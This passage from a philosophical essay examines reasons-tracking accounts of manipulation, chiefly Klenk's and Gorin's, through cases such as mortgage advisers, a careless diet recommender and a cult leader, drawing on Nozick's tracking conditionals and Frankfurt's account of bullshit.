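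Klenk has also weakened his requirement on intention, and now asks only that an influence have the function of affecting people. His example is a subscription that is hard to cancel. The design has the function of locking customers in, which explains why the company's website has it, even if no single employee intended this. Noggle groups Klenk with Baron by the influencer's frame of mind, so the grouping fits Klenk's 2021 account, which is about carelessness, better than his 2024 account, which is about indifference.

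### Which reasons count?

Both versions refer to the target's reasons, so both must specify which kind of reason counts, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises. The influencer might have to be guided by one of the three most relevant candidates: the reasons the target really has, the reasons she has given her own values, or her reasons as the influencer sees them.

Gorin's Futile Treatment case separates the three if the story is changed in two ways. First, Ms. Jackson really can choose to have the treatment. Second, Dr. Rasmussin would have encouraged her to have it if he had expected her to live long enough to benefit, so his influence now depends on whether he expects that. As before, he wants her to refuse, so he tells her the death rate but not the survival rate.

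Suppose the treatment would in fact only make her last months more uncomfortable. Then her actual reasons support refusing, and the doctor is guided by them, so on the outcome version he does not manipulate her. Her own values support having the treatment, because she thinks nothing that might extend her life is futile. If the influencer must be guided by those values, the doctor does manipulate her, because he would have steered her away from the treatment whatever she valued. If the influencer's opinion is what counts, he does not manipulate her, because he believes she has good reason to refuse. But by that standard, a doctor who thought that nobody over eighty had much reason to go on living, and who steered patients accordingly, would not be manipulating them either.

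The story also contains a moral reason, since Dr. Rasmussin thinks a younger or healthier patient would gain more from the treatment. That gives Ms. Jackson a reason to refuse only if her reasons include moral ones. If only her own interests counted, and the treatment would help her a little, he could not appeal to the other patient to show that he was following her reasons.

Most readers will probably think that he manipulates her, which seems to favour the target's own values as the standard. But that standard wrongly implies that James doesn't manipulate his cousin Jacques. Given what Jacques values, he has reason to die if there is no God, and James's plan depends on this. If Jacques had thought a godless life worth living, James would have kept his arguments to himself. So James is guided by Jacques's values, simply because they make the plan work. Jones, the sceptical candidate who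 quoted Scripture in Election, follows the values of religious voters in the same way. When targets reason well from what they already believe and value, an influencer who cares only about what works will follow their values very closely.

On the outcome version, the three standards give these verdicts:

| | Reasons the target really has | Reasons given the target's own values | Reasons as the influencer sees them |
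|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Rasmussin, if the treatment would not help | Does not manipulate | Manipulates | Does not manipulate |
| James | Manipulates | Does not manipulate | Manipulates |

James counts as a manipulator in the last column because he acts for the inheritance, not on any opinion about what Jacques has reason to do.

Philosophers who hold the trickery account have a parallel disagreement about whose standard decides that a belief or an emotion is faulty. Noggle used the manipulator's standard in his 1996 paper, and so did Mills. Hanna prefers an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent. Klenk points out that the manipulator's standard keeps manipulation parallel to deception, which depends on what the deceiver takes to be true, and that it avoids any commitment about which beliefs and emotions really are faulty. These advantages matter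 if manipulation is defined as an attempt to lead people astray, because an attempt depends on what the person making it believes. They matter less on a reasons-tracking account, where the influencer's own opinion might be what keeps him from following the target's reasons.

No single standard gets both cases right on the outcome version. The most promising combination uses the target's actual reasons, as far as the influencer can tell what they are, and adds the means version's demand about method. On this view, James manipulates Jacques because Jacques in fact had no reason to die. Dr. Rasmussin manipulates Ms. Jackson even if he is right about the treatment, because he chose to cite the death rate for its effect on her and not to show her a reason.

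The means version does not entirely avoid the question, as one of Klenk's examples shows. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and Klenk stipulates that there is ample evidence in favour of doing so. Bart's other commitments, such as his views about whom to trust, let him take in only information that supports Donald Trump. But Bart firmly believes that anyone associated with donkeys deserves election, and the donkey is the Democratic Party's symbol, so Kelly appeals to that belief. Klenk says he is unsure whether Kelly manipulates Bart, which is understandable because he has not said which reasons a method must reveal. Given what Bart believes, Kelly has shown him a reason to vote for Biden. But if only real reasons count, Kelly has shown him none, and so manipulates him on the means version.

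### Does a manipulator have to intend the failure?

Massimo Renzo also defines manipulation by the target's reasons, but he thinks it must be intentional. In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021), he held that manipulators intentionally lead people to fail to do what they have reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reasons. For example, someone might play on a colleague's insecurity so that he opposes an anti-discrimination policy he ought to support, or she might get him to support it only to impress the boss. Either way, she influences him through his own deliberation. Knocking him out before the vote would also keep him from acting on his reasons, but it wouldn't be manipulation.

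The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the version in Renzo's 2025 paper, *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*, where the manipulator interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons "in order to induce them to fall short". Renzo explains the wrong in the same terms, as taking over someone's power to act on reasons and turning it against itself.

On this view, Nora manipulates her clients because she gets them to do the right thing out of vanity. Colin does not manipulate his client, because he gives her a good reason and wants her to act on it. Green does not manipulate voters either, since she won their votes with sound arguments, even though she took her policies from the polls. The same is true of the marketer with the accurate poster, whatever made him choose it. Renzo therefore avoids classing ordinary selling as manipulation, but he has to reject Gorin's verdict on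 Global Warming.

Renzo's main example, Bomb, helps show where he disagrees with Klenk. Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb and kill many innocent people. Al knows that this is false. Bianca reasonably concludes that she must kill Clint. In Bomb III, Al is careful and sincerely believes that Clint has a bomb when he persuades Bianca, but he is mistaken. Bianca cannot tell the two situations apart. Renzo holds that she is equally responsible for her decision in both, but that in Bomb her liability to be harmed in Clint's defence is reduced or removed, because Al's liability as her manipulator pre-empts it.

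In a case between these two, Al dislikes Clint, hears a rumour about a bomb and passes it on to Bianca without caring whether it is true. He wants her to attack Clint, but he isn't aiming for her to make a mistake and would be just as happy if the rumour turned out to be true. On Klenk's view he manipulates her, because he chose the rumour for its effect. Renzo's wording seems to imply that he doesn't, since he did not aim to make her fall short of her reasons.

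That looks like the wrong result, but Renzo has a partial answer. If Al presents the rumour as solid evidence, he means Bianca to trust it more than she should, so he intentionally interferes with how she responds to her reasons. Indifferent people often have to hide their indifference to be persuasive, so Renzo can count many of them as manipulators. If Al instead tells her that it is only a rumour, that he hasn't checked it, and that he hates Clint, it is much less tempting to call him a manipulator.

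Renzo's account has more trouble with manipulators who don't know what they are doing. In an example from Kate Manne, described in the encyclopedia entry, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. She does not consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but the presents are plausibly a manipulative attempt to do so. Renzo could say that Joan intends this without being aware of it, or deny that she manipulates anyone. Klenk's account does not require such an intention. He describes people who sulk, charm and pressure others because they are consumed, sometimes without realizing it, by a need to get what they want, and who never try to be persuasive.

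## Can the account be stated as a test of what the influencer would otherwise have done?

People who sulk or charm without knowing why cannot say what guided them, but an observer can consider what they would have done in other circumstances. The earlier contrast between Marta and Colin depended on what each would have told a client who was about to sell her house.

The account can be stated as a test, the tracking conditional: if the target's reasons had not supported the outcome, the influencer would not have used this influence. The conditional is true of Marta, who would not have advised the woman who was selling to fix the rate, but false of Colin, who would have. On the simplest form of the account, people manipulate exactly when the conditional is false of them.

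The conditional has a counterpart: if the target's reasons had supported the outcome, the influencer would have used this influence. This is true of both Marta and Colin, but false of a malicious adviser who recommends fixing only to clients who are about to sell, because he likes to see them pay the penalty.

### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar pair of conditionals to explain knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick 1988), a chapter abridged from his 1981 book, he proposed that to know something, a person needs a true belief that she would not hold if it were false and would hold if it were true. A belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth".

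Nozick included both conditions because a belief can meet one of them by luck. Suppose a man is floating in a tank while operators stimulate his brain, and they make him believe that he is floating in a tank. He would not believe this if he were anywhere else. But the operators could just as easily have made him believe that he was at home in bed, so it is not true that he would believe he was in the tank if he were in it. Nozick concludes that the man does not know where he is.

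Whether someone manipulates depends only on the tracking conditional, not on its twin. Suppose an adviser never recommends fixing to anyone it would harm, but mentions it to suitable clients only when he happens to remember. The tracking conditional is true of him and the twin is false. His clients could complain that he is unhelpful, but not that he manipulates them. The twin is still useful for distinguishing the malicious adviser from Colin, since both fail the tracking conditional.

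Philosophers usually evaluate such conditionals by asking whether the "then" part holds in the situations most like the actual one in which the "if" part holds. If the "if" part is already true, the most similar situation is the actual one. The twin is therefore automatically true of anyone who gives advice that the target's reasons do support. Keith DeRose made the same point about Nozick in a footnote, saying that the condition about true beliefs "automatically holds whenever true belief is present". McGlynn (2008), in *DeRose on the Tracking Account*, found the remark puzzling. Nozick certainly meant the condition to demand more, since he also asks whether the person would believe the thing in other close situations where it is true.

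The standard reading causes more trouble when the advice is bad. Suppose Marta misreads a payslip and recommends fixing to a client it does not suit. Conditionals of this kind can have a true "if" part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he shows now, which someone might say to argue that he did take it. The client's reasons did not support fixing and Marta recommended it anyway, so the tracking conditional is false of her, and the standard reading makes her a manipulator because of a mistake.

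A defender can avoid this by applying the conditional to what Marta believed the client's reasons were. She would not have recommended fixing if she had thought it wrong for the client, so she passes. However, the careless influencer who sincerely believes in his advice but has not checked it also passes.

### Klenk's two conditionals and Mr Spock

The tracking conditional suits the outcome version of the account because it is about what would happen if the target's reasons were different. For the means version, Klenk's manuscript on interpersonal manipulation gives two conditionals about the method instead. According to Negligence I, if a method had not revealed to the target reasons for doing what the influencer wants, the influencer would have chosen a different method. According to Negligence II, if the influencer had chosen a given method, that method would have revealed reasons to the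 target. The names are confusing because the conditionals are true of careful influencers and false of negligent ones. Klenk's formal rule is that people manipulate if they violate either conditional, although elsewhere in the manuscript he writes of violating both.

Negligence I gives the verdicts he wants on Piotr and Nora. Piotr would have dropped his honest comparison of the deals if it had not shown clients their reasons. Nora used flattery even though it showed her clients no reasons.

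Klenk added Negligence II because of a case about Mr Spock, the rigorously logical character in *Star Trek*. Suppose you can influence Spock only by sending him written proofs, which necessarily reveal reasons to him. Klenk thinks you could still manipulate him, since people can use a good process for a bad purpose. But you cannot violate Negligence I, because it concerns what you would have done if your proofs had not revealed reasons to Spock, which Klenk has stipulated is impossible. On the orthodox view, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, conditionals with an impossible "if" part are all true, or at least not false.

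Negligence II does not solve the problem. You chose to send proofs, and proofs reveal reasons to Spock, so the conditional "if you had chosen proofs, they would have revealed reasons" is true. It stays true if we also consider nearby situations, as Nozick does, because proofs reveal reasons to Spock in all of them. Both conditionals are true of you, so by Klenk's rule you are not manipulating Spock, however wicked your plans are.

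On the standard reading, Negligence II is redundant, because anyone who violates it also violates Negligence I. Negligence II is false only if the influencer chose a method that did not reveal reasons, as Nora did. Negligence I is then false too, because the method failed to reveal reasons and the influencer did not choose a different one.

Klenk could reject the orthodox view. It does seem true that if proofs had revealed nothing to Spock but had still moved him, a schemer would have sent them. The same conditional seems false of an honest teacher. Williamson thinks that when such conditionals look false, people are relying on a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong. A definition of manipulation that required some of them to be false would therefore depend on an unresolved dispute in logic.

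Klenk could also drop "necessarily" and suppose that Spock might fall ill and stop following proofs. But proofs would still be the only method available, so neither the honest teacher nor the schemer could have chosen another, and Negligence I would be false of both. Klenk would have to say instead that the influencer would not have used *this* method, as in the tracking conditional.

The problem arises with clear-headed voters as well as with aliens. In 2024, Klenk imagined a trickster like Donald Trump discovering that voters were rational and fully informed. The trickster would switch to good arguments, and Klenk's intuition was that he would still be acting manipulatively, because he would care only about whether the arguments worked. Yet Negligence I is true of him. If one of his arguments had revealed no reasons, he would have replaced it, because these voters would have ignored it.

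A better conditional would hold the method's effectiveness fixed. If the argument had moved voters just as well without revealing any reasons, the trickster would still have used it, but an honest candidate would not have. Klenk came close to this in an earlier paper, where he imagined the manipulator thinking he would have chosen his method even if it had not revealed the target's reasons.

Still, adding a detail to the "if" part of a conditional can change whether it is true. A match would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen. Marta would not have recommended fixing if her client had been about to sell, but she would have if the client had also hidden this from her. Anyone who tests influencers this way has to decide which details to add, and needs a reason for the decision.

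### Guilt in reserve, a backup and an editor

The tracking conditional also depends on what counts as "this influence". Ruth wants her brother Tom to come to their mother's birthday. She tells him that their mother is frail and has asked for him, and that he is free that weekend. Tom agrees that he should come. If he'd had an important job interview that day, Ruth's argument would have failed, and she would have made him feel guilty instead.

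The tracking conditional is true of Ruth if the influence is the argument she gave, because she would not have given it if Tom had had an interview. It is false if the influence is working on Tom until he comes, because she would have done that either way.

The narrower description seems right. Ruth was ready to manipulate Tom, but she did not have to. Gorin makes a comparable judgment about a case invented by Harry Frankfurt, in which Black can control Jones's brain and will step in unless Jones does what Black wants. Jones does it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Gorin says Black does not manipulate Jones, although he would have if he had intervened.

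But with the narrow description, the test also misses manipulators who vary their pitch. Suppose that Colin tells clients who are staying put that their payments can't go up, and tells clients who are selling that rates this low will never come back. If a client who is staying had been selling, he would have given her a different argument. The tracking conditional is now true of him, but only because he has learned a second pitch.

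The same problem arises for knowledge. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well, but if he had been ill, her relatives would have told her that he was well. She knows that he is well, even though she would have believed it in any case. Nozick's solution was to consider only what she would believe by the same method, looking at him.

Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, shows that the verdict can depend on where the conditional mentions the method. Suppose the grandmother sees too poorly to tell a sick boy from a healthy one. If her grandson were ill, she would not believe *by looking* that he was well, because she would be relying on her relatives. So a conditional that mentions the method only in its "then" part is true of her, although she doesn't know that he is well. The tracking conditional mentions the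 influence in its "then" part, so Colin can pass just by being ready to switch.

A defender of the account could move the influencer's way of choosing what to say into the "if" part of the conditional. The test would then be that if the target's reasons had not supported the outcome, and the influencer had chosen what to say in the same way, she would not have tried to bring it about. This counts Colin as manipulative, because he chooses whichever line will sell the deal. It treats Ruth more harshly, because she might choose by using a good argument if there is one and guilt if there isn't.

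Keeping the way of choosing fixed also helps with backups. Suppose the bank has fitted Marta with a device like Black's, which would have made her tell the client to fix if she had been about to advise against it. Marta recommends fixing because it suits the client, and the device never switches on. She has done nothing manipulative, but she would have said the same thing whatever the client's plans, so the original tracking conditional is false of her. The revised conditional is true, because it covers only cases in which she chooses in her usual way, and the device would have bypassed that way of choosing.

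Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, compares such cases to a rock that breaks a window just before a bird would have flown into it. The rock broke the window, even though it would have broken anyway. He also shows that holding the method fixed does not rule out every backup, because the backup can use the same method. Suppose that if the grandson had been ill, he would have played lazily in the sandpit, and his grandmother would have looked at him and decided that he was just tired. Similarly, suppose that if Marta's client had been selling, an estate agent would have mistakenly sent Marta a letter saying that the client was staying. Marta would then have used her ordinary careful judgment and recommended fixing. The client was in fact staying and the letter was never sent, so it has no bearing on how Marta treated her.

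Describing the method in more detail to exclude this creates other problems. Barrington considers describing the grandmother's method as watching her grandson zip around. She would then have to watch him zip around even when he is ill, so she could not tell that he was ill, and her belief would fail the test. Similarly, if Marta's way of choosing were "advising a client whose file shows that she is staying", she would give the same advice to a client who was selling but had that file, and she would count as a manipulator under the test. The defender does better to return to reasons as Marta took them to be and accept the problem with carelessness.

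Suppose an advertiser sends a magazine an advertisement saying that a hand cream eases arthritis, without caring whether it does. The editor checks every medical claim, and she prints the advertisement only because trials support this one. If readers had had no reason to buy the cream, they would never have seen the advertisement. So if the influence is the printed advertisement, the tracking conditional is true of the advertiser, but only because the editor was following her readers' reasons. If the influence is his sending it in, the conditional is false, because he would have sent it in anyway.

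Experienced advertisers learn what editors will accept. Suppose this advertiser would not have written anything his editor would reject. Then even what he submits depends on whether the cream works. On the outcome version he does not manipulate anyone, just as Marta does not when she warns clients only because a regulator audits her files. On the means version he still manipulates people if he chose his wording because it sells. Spock acts as the editor for those who write to him, since he accepts only good proofs.

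In the last case, the target has overwhelming reason to accept the outcome. A pharmacist tells a confused customer not to drink bleach. To apply the tracking conditional, we must imagine that the customer had no reason to avoid drinking it, perhaps because bleach was harmless. If chemists had known it was harmless, the pharmacist would have said nothing, but if everyone had still thought it was deadly, she would have given the same warning. Nothing we know about the pharmacist settles which of these to imagine.

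Remote alternatives also cause trouble for tests of knowledge that ask what someone would have believed if the facts had been different. Zhao discusses a man called Ernie who drops a bag into a well-maintained rubbish chute and concludes that it is in the basement. He surely knows this, yet he would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down. In Barrington's example, a man knows that his friend Frank was in a country that a nuclear bomb wiped out, so he knows that Frank is dead. But anyone there who had been standing on his head, wrapped in tin foil, with a mouthful of tomato juice and humming the birthday song, would have survived. Saving Frank this way would change less of history than removing the bomb, so in the nearest situation where Frank is alive, he was doing all that, and the man would still have believed he was dead.

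The alternative is less remote if we describe the pharmacist's influence more narrowly, as a warning about the bottle in the customer's hand. We then only need to imagine that someone had rinsed out the bottle and filled it with water. If the pharmacist had known that, she would not have warned him. By contrast, a shop that prints "do not drink" on every bottle to satisfy its insurers would have printed it even on a bottle of water.

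Suppose cruelty is necessarily wrong, and a preacher shames a man into believing that it is wrong. The man could not have lacked good reason to believe this. On the orthodox view, a conditional with an impossible antecedent is automatically true, so the preacher satisfies the tracking conditional whatever methods he uses. The outcome version therefore implies that nobody can manipulate people into believing necessary truths, which gives it a Spock problem of its own.

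| | Tracking conditional true if the influence is | Tracking conditional false if the influence is |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | giving Tom this argument | working on Tom until he comes |
| Marta with the device | advice she works out for herself | the words "fix your rate" |
| The advertiser | the printed advertisement | sending the advertisement in |
| The pharmacist | a warning about this bottle | a warning about bleach, if nobody had found out that it was harmless |

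In the cases of Marta and the advertiser, the sensible description picks out what the influencer contributed. But the conditional gives no reason to prefer that description. A theorist prefers it because he already knows that Marta was guided by her client's reasons and that the advertiser was not guided by his readers'.

### A numerical measure

Advisers are not perfectly consistent, so it may be better to ask how likely they are to use an influence. One measure is the probability that an adviser recommends fixing when the client's reasons support it, minus the probability that he recommends it when they don't. The result lies between −1 and 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

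| Adviser | Recommends fixing when reasons support it | Recommends fixing when they do not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Indifferent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Malicious | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

The honest adviser's 0.1 allows for misread payslips and bad days. The indifferent adviser scores 0 because his recommendation does not depend on the client's reasons. He would also score 0 if he recommended fixing to one client in ten, chosen at random.

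The malicious adviser's advice, like the honest adviser's and unlike the indifferent adviser's, depends strongly on the client's reasons. A client who knew his habits could do well by doing the opposite of what he said. He consults his clients' reasons to find out whom he can harm, so it is not quite true that he ignores those reasons. To count him as a manipulator, the account has to require that the target's reasons guide the influencer towards what those reasons support.

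The two probabilities in the table correspond to the twin and the tracking conditional. On this measure the twin no longer holds automatically, because Marta could have recommended fixing to one suitable client without having been likely to do so. Probabilistic theories of conditionals can share this feature. David Lewis's theory makes it a logical truth that a conditional holds whenever both its parts are true, but Leitgeb has developed a probabilistic theory that does not include this principle as a logical truth.

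Subtracting one probability from the other can be misleading, however. Suppose a shy adviser recommends fixing to 30% of suitable clients and never to unsuitable ones, while a pushy adviser recommends it to 90% of suitable clients and 50% of unsuitable ones. The shy adviser scores 0.3 and the pushy one 0.4, but the pushy adviser should not score higher if the point is to find manipulators. Reporting both probabilities separately avoids this, because the probability for unsuitable clients matters most for manipulation, and the other mostly measures helpfulness.

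Colin's files contain no unsuitable clients, so an inspector who wanted to measure his score would have to send him pairs of actors whose stories were identical except for their plans to sell. A tester can do the same with a language model by changing one line in a prompt. The score would describe the adviser's habits and not any particular conversation, so an adviser who scores 0.8 might still have recommended fixing to one client only because he wanted to go home.

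Klenk's manuscript contains a related suggestion, which is roughly that an investigator could build a causal model and look for cases where the influencer could have used a method that reveals reasons but chose one that does not. His 2024 proposal similarly compares the method an influencer chose with the one she would have chosen if she had aimed to reveal reasons. Such a test would identify Nora, who could have explained the deal instead of flattering her clients. It would miss the trickster with the rational voters, because he gives the same arguments that an honest candidate would give.

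### What actually explains the choice

The alternative is to define manipulation by what explains the influencer's choice, without conditionals. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) says that manipulators ultimately choose a means of influence because it is effective and not because it reveals reasons. His 2024 definition is also about explanation, and he mentions counterfactual comparisons only as an initial idea for putting it into practice.

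Looking at what actually explains the influence easily handles most of the difficult cases. Marta recommended fixing because it suited her client, and the device plays no part in the explanation because it never switched on. The advertiser wrote his advertisement to sell cream, and the editor's standards explain only why the magazine printed it. The pharmacist warned her customer because bleach is poisonous, and we don't need to consider what she would have done if it weren't. Whether you manipulated Spock by sending him a proof depends on why you sent it.

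Barrington makes a similar point about knowledge. He thinks Nozick's trouble with backups would disappear if Nozick explicitly required the fact to cause the belief, although he also argues that causation leaves out justification. Nozick had considered a causal condition but preferred his conditionals, partly because it is hard to specify the type of causal connection that knowledge needs.

An explanatory account of manipulation has the same difficulty. The client's reasons help to explain the malicious adviser's recommendations, but in the wrong way. The trickster with the rational voters is a harder case. He wants to reveal reasons to them because nothing else will win their votes, so that aim does explain his choice of arguments. Klenk needs the word "ultimately" to count the trickster as a manipulator, and in the manuscript Klenk says that a manipulator does not pursue the revealing of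 reasons "as a final end".

But hardly anyone values an explanation for its own sake. A doctor who carefully explains what a drug does explains it so that her patient will take it and recover. If avoiding manipulation required her to value the explanation for its own sake, she would be manipulating him. She presumably differs from the trickster in that she would not have used an empty argument, even if it had worked just as well. This is a claim about what she would otherwise have done, and it is the same conditional that repaired Negligence I.

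The question of what the influencer would otherwise have done also arises when people have mixed motives. Suppose that Marta earns a commission and also cares whether her clients understand the deal, and that either motive alone would have led her to give this client the same explanation. Klenk's 2024 test is whether the aim of revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in her choice. If "decisive" means that she would have chosen differently without this aim, it was not decisive, because the commission would have been enough. Her greed is then a backup like the bank's device, except that it is part of her own mind. A defender of the account can say that her concern for the client moved her and her greed played no part. That may be so, but Marta herself might not be able to tell.

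Manipulation is therefore harder to detect if it is defined by explanation. In the manuscript, Klenk claimed his conditionals had the advantage that investigators could assess manipulation without establishing what anyone intended. He gives up some of that advantage if the definition depends on the real explanation of a choice, since an inspector can vary an actor's story but cannot observe which motive an adviser acted on.

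The conditionals are still useful as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, philosophers now generally agree that a cause can't simply be defined as something without which the effect would not have happened, but even critics of that definition have to explain why causes and such conditionals are so closely connected. Similarly, if Colin recommends fixing to every actor the inspector sends, whatever their plans, the most likely explanation is that their plans don't matter to him. His lawyer might reply that the bank had ordered him to say it, or that someone had given him false information about the actors' plans, and the inspector could then check that claim.

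## Does the account condemn people who are sincere but careless?

Lena is a different kind of person from Colin, but she too would give all of the inspector's actors the same advice. She used to have migraines. She gave up wheat, the migraines stopped, and she now recommends the diet to anyone who mentions a headache. She has never looked up whether trials support it, or wondered what else changed in her life that month. When her friend Omar tells her about his migraines, she says, "Give up wheat. Mine went in two weeks." She believes this and wants him to feel better, and she gains nothing by saying it.

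Suppose the diet would help Omar, although Lena's migraines stopped because she had left a stressful job. If the diet had been useless for him, she would have drawn the same conclusion from her own experience and given him the same advice. The tracking conditional is therefore false of her, and on the simplest form of the account she manipulates Omar. She would also score 0 on the numerical measure, as an indifferent adviser would.

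Yet hardly anyone would call her manipulative. She is gullible, and perhaps irresponsible about other people's health. Omar could fairly complain that she should have looked it up, but not that she had used him.

A careless adviser might still have failed the simple test if she had taken more trouble. A medieval physician who bled his patients had studied for years, but he fails too, because his textbooks recommended bleeding whether or not it worked. The tracking conditional is false whenever nothing connects an influencer's advice to the target's real reasons, and ignorance can break that connection as easily as indifference.

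### Honest arguments that reveal nothing

The means version doesn't clear Lena, although it looks more promising for her because she told Omar about her recovery to show him a reason. She would have told him even if her story had been no evidence, so she doesn't satisfy both of Klenk's conditionals about method.

The conditionals give an even harsher result for people who explain things badly. Walter, a retired engineer, sees that his neighbour's boiler is dangerous and wants her to have it serviced. He explains why honestly, but gets so tangled up in flue pressures that she understands none of it. She books the service because he seems to know what he is talking about. His explanation revealed no reasons to her, so the second conditional is false of him, and by Klenk's formal rule he manipulates her, even though he doesn't seem manipulative at all.

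Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, reaches the opposite verdict on people like Walter. He adopts a narrow reading of his view, on which only the influencer's motives determine whether an influence is manipulation, over a wider one, on which facts about the target also matter. On the narrow reading, someone who tries to reveal reasons and fails does not manipulate, while someone who is aiming at something else and happens to reveal reasons does.

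His example is an organisation that decides, for ethical reasons, to tell people how its algorithm works, and then has to choose between text and short videos. If it chooses videos because it expects people to learn more from them, it does not manipulate anyone, and on the narrow reading this is true even if nobody learns anything. If it chooses them to win favour, it manipulates people even if they learn a lot. Its ethical reasons for disclosing the information do not change this, because the account concerns the choice of method.

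Klenk defends the narrow reading by comparing manipulation with deception. Suppose a man thinks his safe is in the cellar and tells a burglar that it is upstairs, not knowing that his wife moved it upstairs that morning. He has tried to deceive the burglar, even though what he said was true. If we judge deceivers by what they were trying to do, it seems reasonable to judge manipulators the same way.

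The narrow reading is plausible, but it conflicts with the conditionals as Klenk wrote them, which are about what a method in fact reveals. He would have to rewrite them in terms of what the influencer believes. If Walter had thought his explanation would reveal nothing to his neighbour, he would have tried a different one, and if Lena had thought her story was no evidence, she would have kept it to herself.

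### What the influencer would do after a change of mind

The revision of the tracking conditional that excused Marta when she misread a payslip also excuses Lena. If she had come to believe the diet was useless, she would have stopped recommending it. Colin, by contrast, has known for years that some of his clients would do better not to fix, but this doesn't change what he tells them.

An inspector could apply this test by giving advisers new information about the product and seeing whether their advice changed. Lena would change her advice once she had read the trials, or at least once she believed them.

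However, some people avoid evidence that might change their minds. Grant sells a vitamin supplement that he believes in. The manufacturer has sent him the results of a large trial, but he leaves them unopened because he suspects they are unfavorable. He passes the revised test, since he would stop selling the supplement if he came to believe it was useless. But he seems closer to Colin than to Lena, because he would have opened the results at once if he had expected good news to show customers. A defender of the account can answer that the test should also cover how an influencer manages his beliefs. Grant's income guides what he lets himself find out, and so indirectly guides his advice, whereas Lena has merely never thought of checking.

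Jason Hanna raised a harder case against Noggle's view that the manipulator's own standards decide which beliefs and emotions are faulty. He imagined a religious cult leader who recruits with the tactics cults are notorious for, short of coercion. The leader sincerely thinks these tactics help recruits see the truth and decide wisely about joining, so by his own standards he is improving their minds. He is just as much of a problem for a reasons-tracking account that goes by what the influencer believes, because he thinks his recruits have excellent reasons to join and that his tactics reveal those reasons.

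A religious leader who sincerely believes his doctrine is still a manipulator on the means version if his method is insincere. In "love bombing", members shower a newcomer with affection until she commits herself, and then stop. The leader knows that the members are exaggerating their affection on his instructions, so he can't believe that it shows the newcomer how much they care about her.

This answer works only for tactics that involve some pretence. Suppose the leader instead keeps recruits awake for three nights because he believes exhaustion opens the mind to God. He tells them this and goes without sleep himself. If the account goes by his beliefs, he does not manipulate them. If it requires him to have good evidence for his beliefs, he does manipulate them, but so does Lena, whose evidence for the diet is no better than his evidence about exhaustion.

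A defender can accept that this leader is a dangerous fool and not a manipulator. Readers who disagree will probably point out that three nights without sleep leave recruits less able to think, whereas Omar can weigh Lena's advice as well as he could before. This explains the difference well, but it appeals to damage to the target's reasoning, which Gorin and Klenk both leave out of their definitions. Someone who wants to call the leader a manipulator but not Lena may have to include such damage in the definition.

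### Carelessness, indifference and bullshit

Klenk's change from "careless" to "indifferent" helps Lena, because "careless" can mean either inattentive or uncaring. An inattentive driver would still be horrified to hit someone, while a driver who doesn't care at all about pedestrians may drive perfectly because he doesn't want to dent his car. Lena is like the first driver and Iago is like the second. Klenk describes Iago as scheming, clever and highly deliberate, yet utterly negligent about Othello's reasons.

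Harry Frankfurt had drawn a similar distinction in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, because he wants to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter can ignore it. Frankfurt rejected the idea that bullshit is simply careless work, like badly made furniture, because advertisers and politicians employ skilled people who labour over every word while neglecting the truth of what they say.

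In one of Frankfurt's examples, Fania Pascal had just had her tonsils out and told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. As Frankfurt interprets the story, Wittgenstein objected that she wasn't even trying to get it right, not that she had made a mistake.

Klenk thinks manipulation is closer to bullshit than to lying. The malicious adviser who recommends fixing only to clients it will harm resembles a liar, since he has to find out their reasons in order to lead them the wrong way. Colin resembles a bullshitter. Lena resembles neither, because she is trying, though not very hard, to tell Omar something true and useful.

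Whether someone is trying can depend on what is at stake. Suppose Omar also has epilepsy, and Lena tells him that the diet will let him stop taking his tablets. If she won't spend five minutes reading the leaflet in the box, it is hard to believe that she cares what happens to him. Caring whether something is good for a person normally involves making some effort to find out, and more effort when a mistake could kill him. So carelessness about evidence can be a sign of indifference, but it is only a sign. If Lena is completely convinced that Omar can stop taking his tablets, she is not a manipulator, even though she is putting him in danger.

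Sincerity is not a complete defence, either. Colin presumably believes that his client should fix her rate, and he is right, but his belief plays no part in why he tells her so. We can imagine a version of Lena who believes in the diet but recommends it because she enjoys being the person with the remedy. If she had lost faith in the diet, she would have recommended magnesium just as confidently. Omar gets the same advice from this Lena, but she is interested in his gratitude, not his migraines. An account based on indifference should treat her much as it treats Colin. Yet she passes the revised test, because she would not have recommended giving up wheat if she had thought it useless. This is another reason to prefer an account based on what actually moved the influencer to one based on a conditional.

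### Manipulation without a plan

So far, Lena's good intentions have been a strong defence. Marcia Baron and Kate Manne both argue that people can manipulate without meaning to, which might seem to weaken that defence. For Baron, manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she adds that they need not be aware of having this aim.

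Suppose Omar tries the diet for a week and gives up. Lena raises the subject at every meal. When he orders pasta she goes quiet, and once she remarks that some people seem to like being ill. She has no strategy, and if asked, she would say she was only trying to help. Many people would now call her manipulative, and Baron's description fits her well.

Lena's silences would be just as manipulative if a dozen trials had shown that the diet worked, so her ignorance about the diet is not what makes them manipulative. The recklessness Baron describes concerns how someone influences others, while Lena's original fault concerned the evidence for what she recommended, and an influencer can have either fault without the other.

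The example also favours the means version of the account. Lena still believes that Omar has good reason to give up wheat, and she would leave him alone if she stopped believing it. The outcome version, even applied to her beliefs, therefore implies that she does not manipulate him. The means version implies that she does, because going quiet over the pasta shows him nothing about his migraines.

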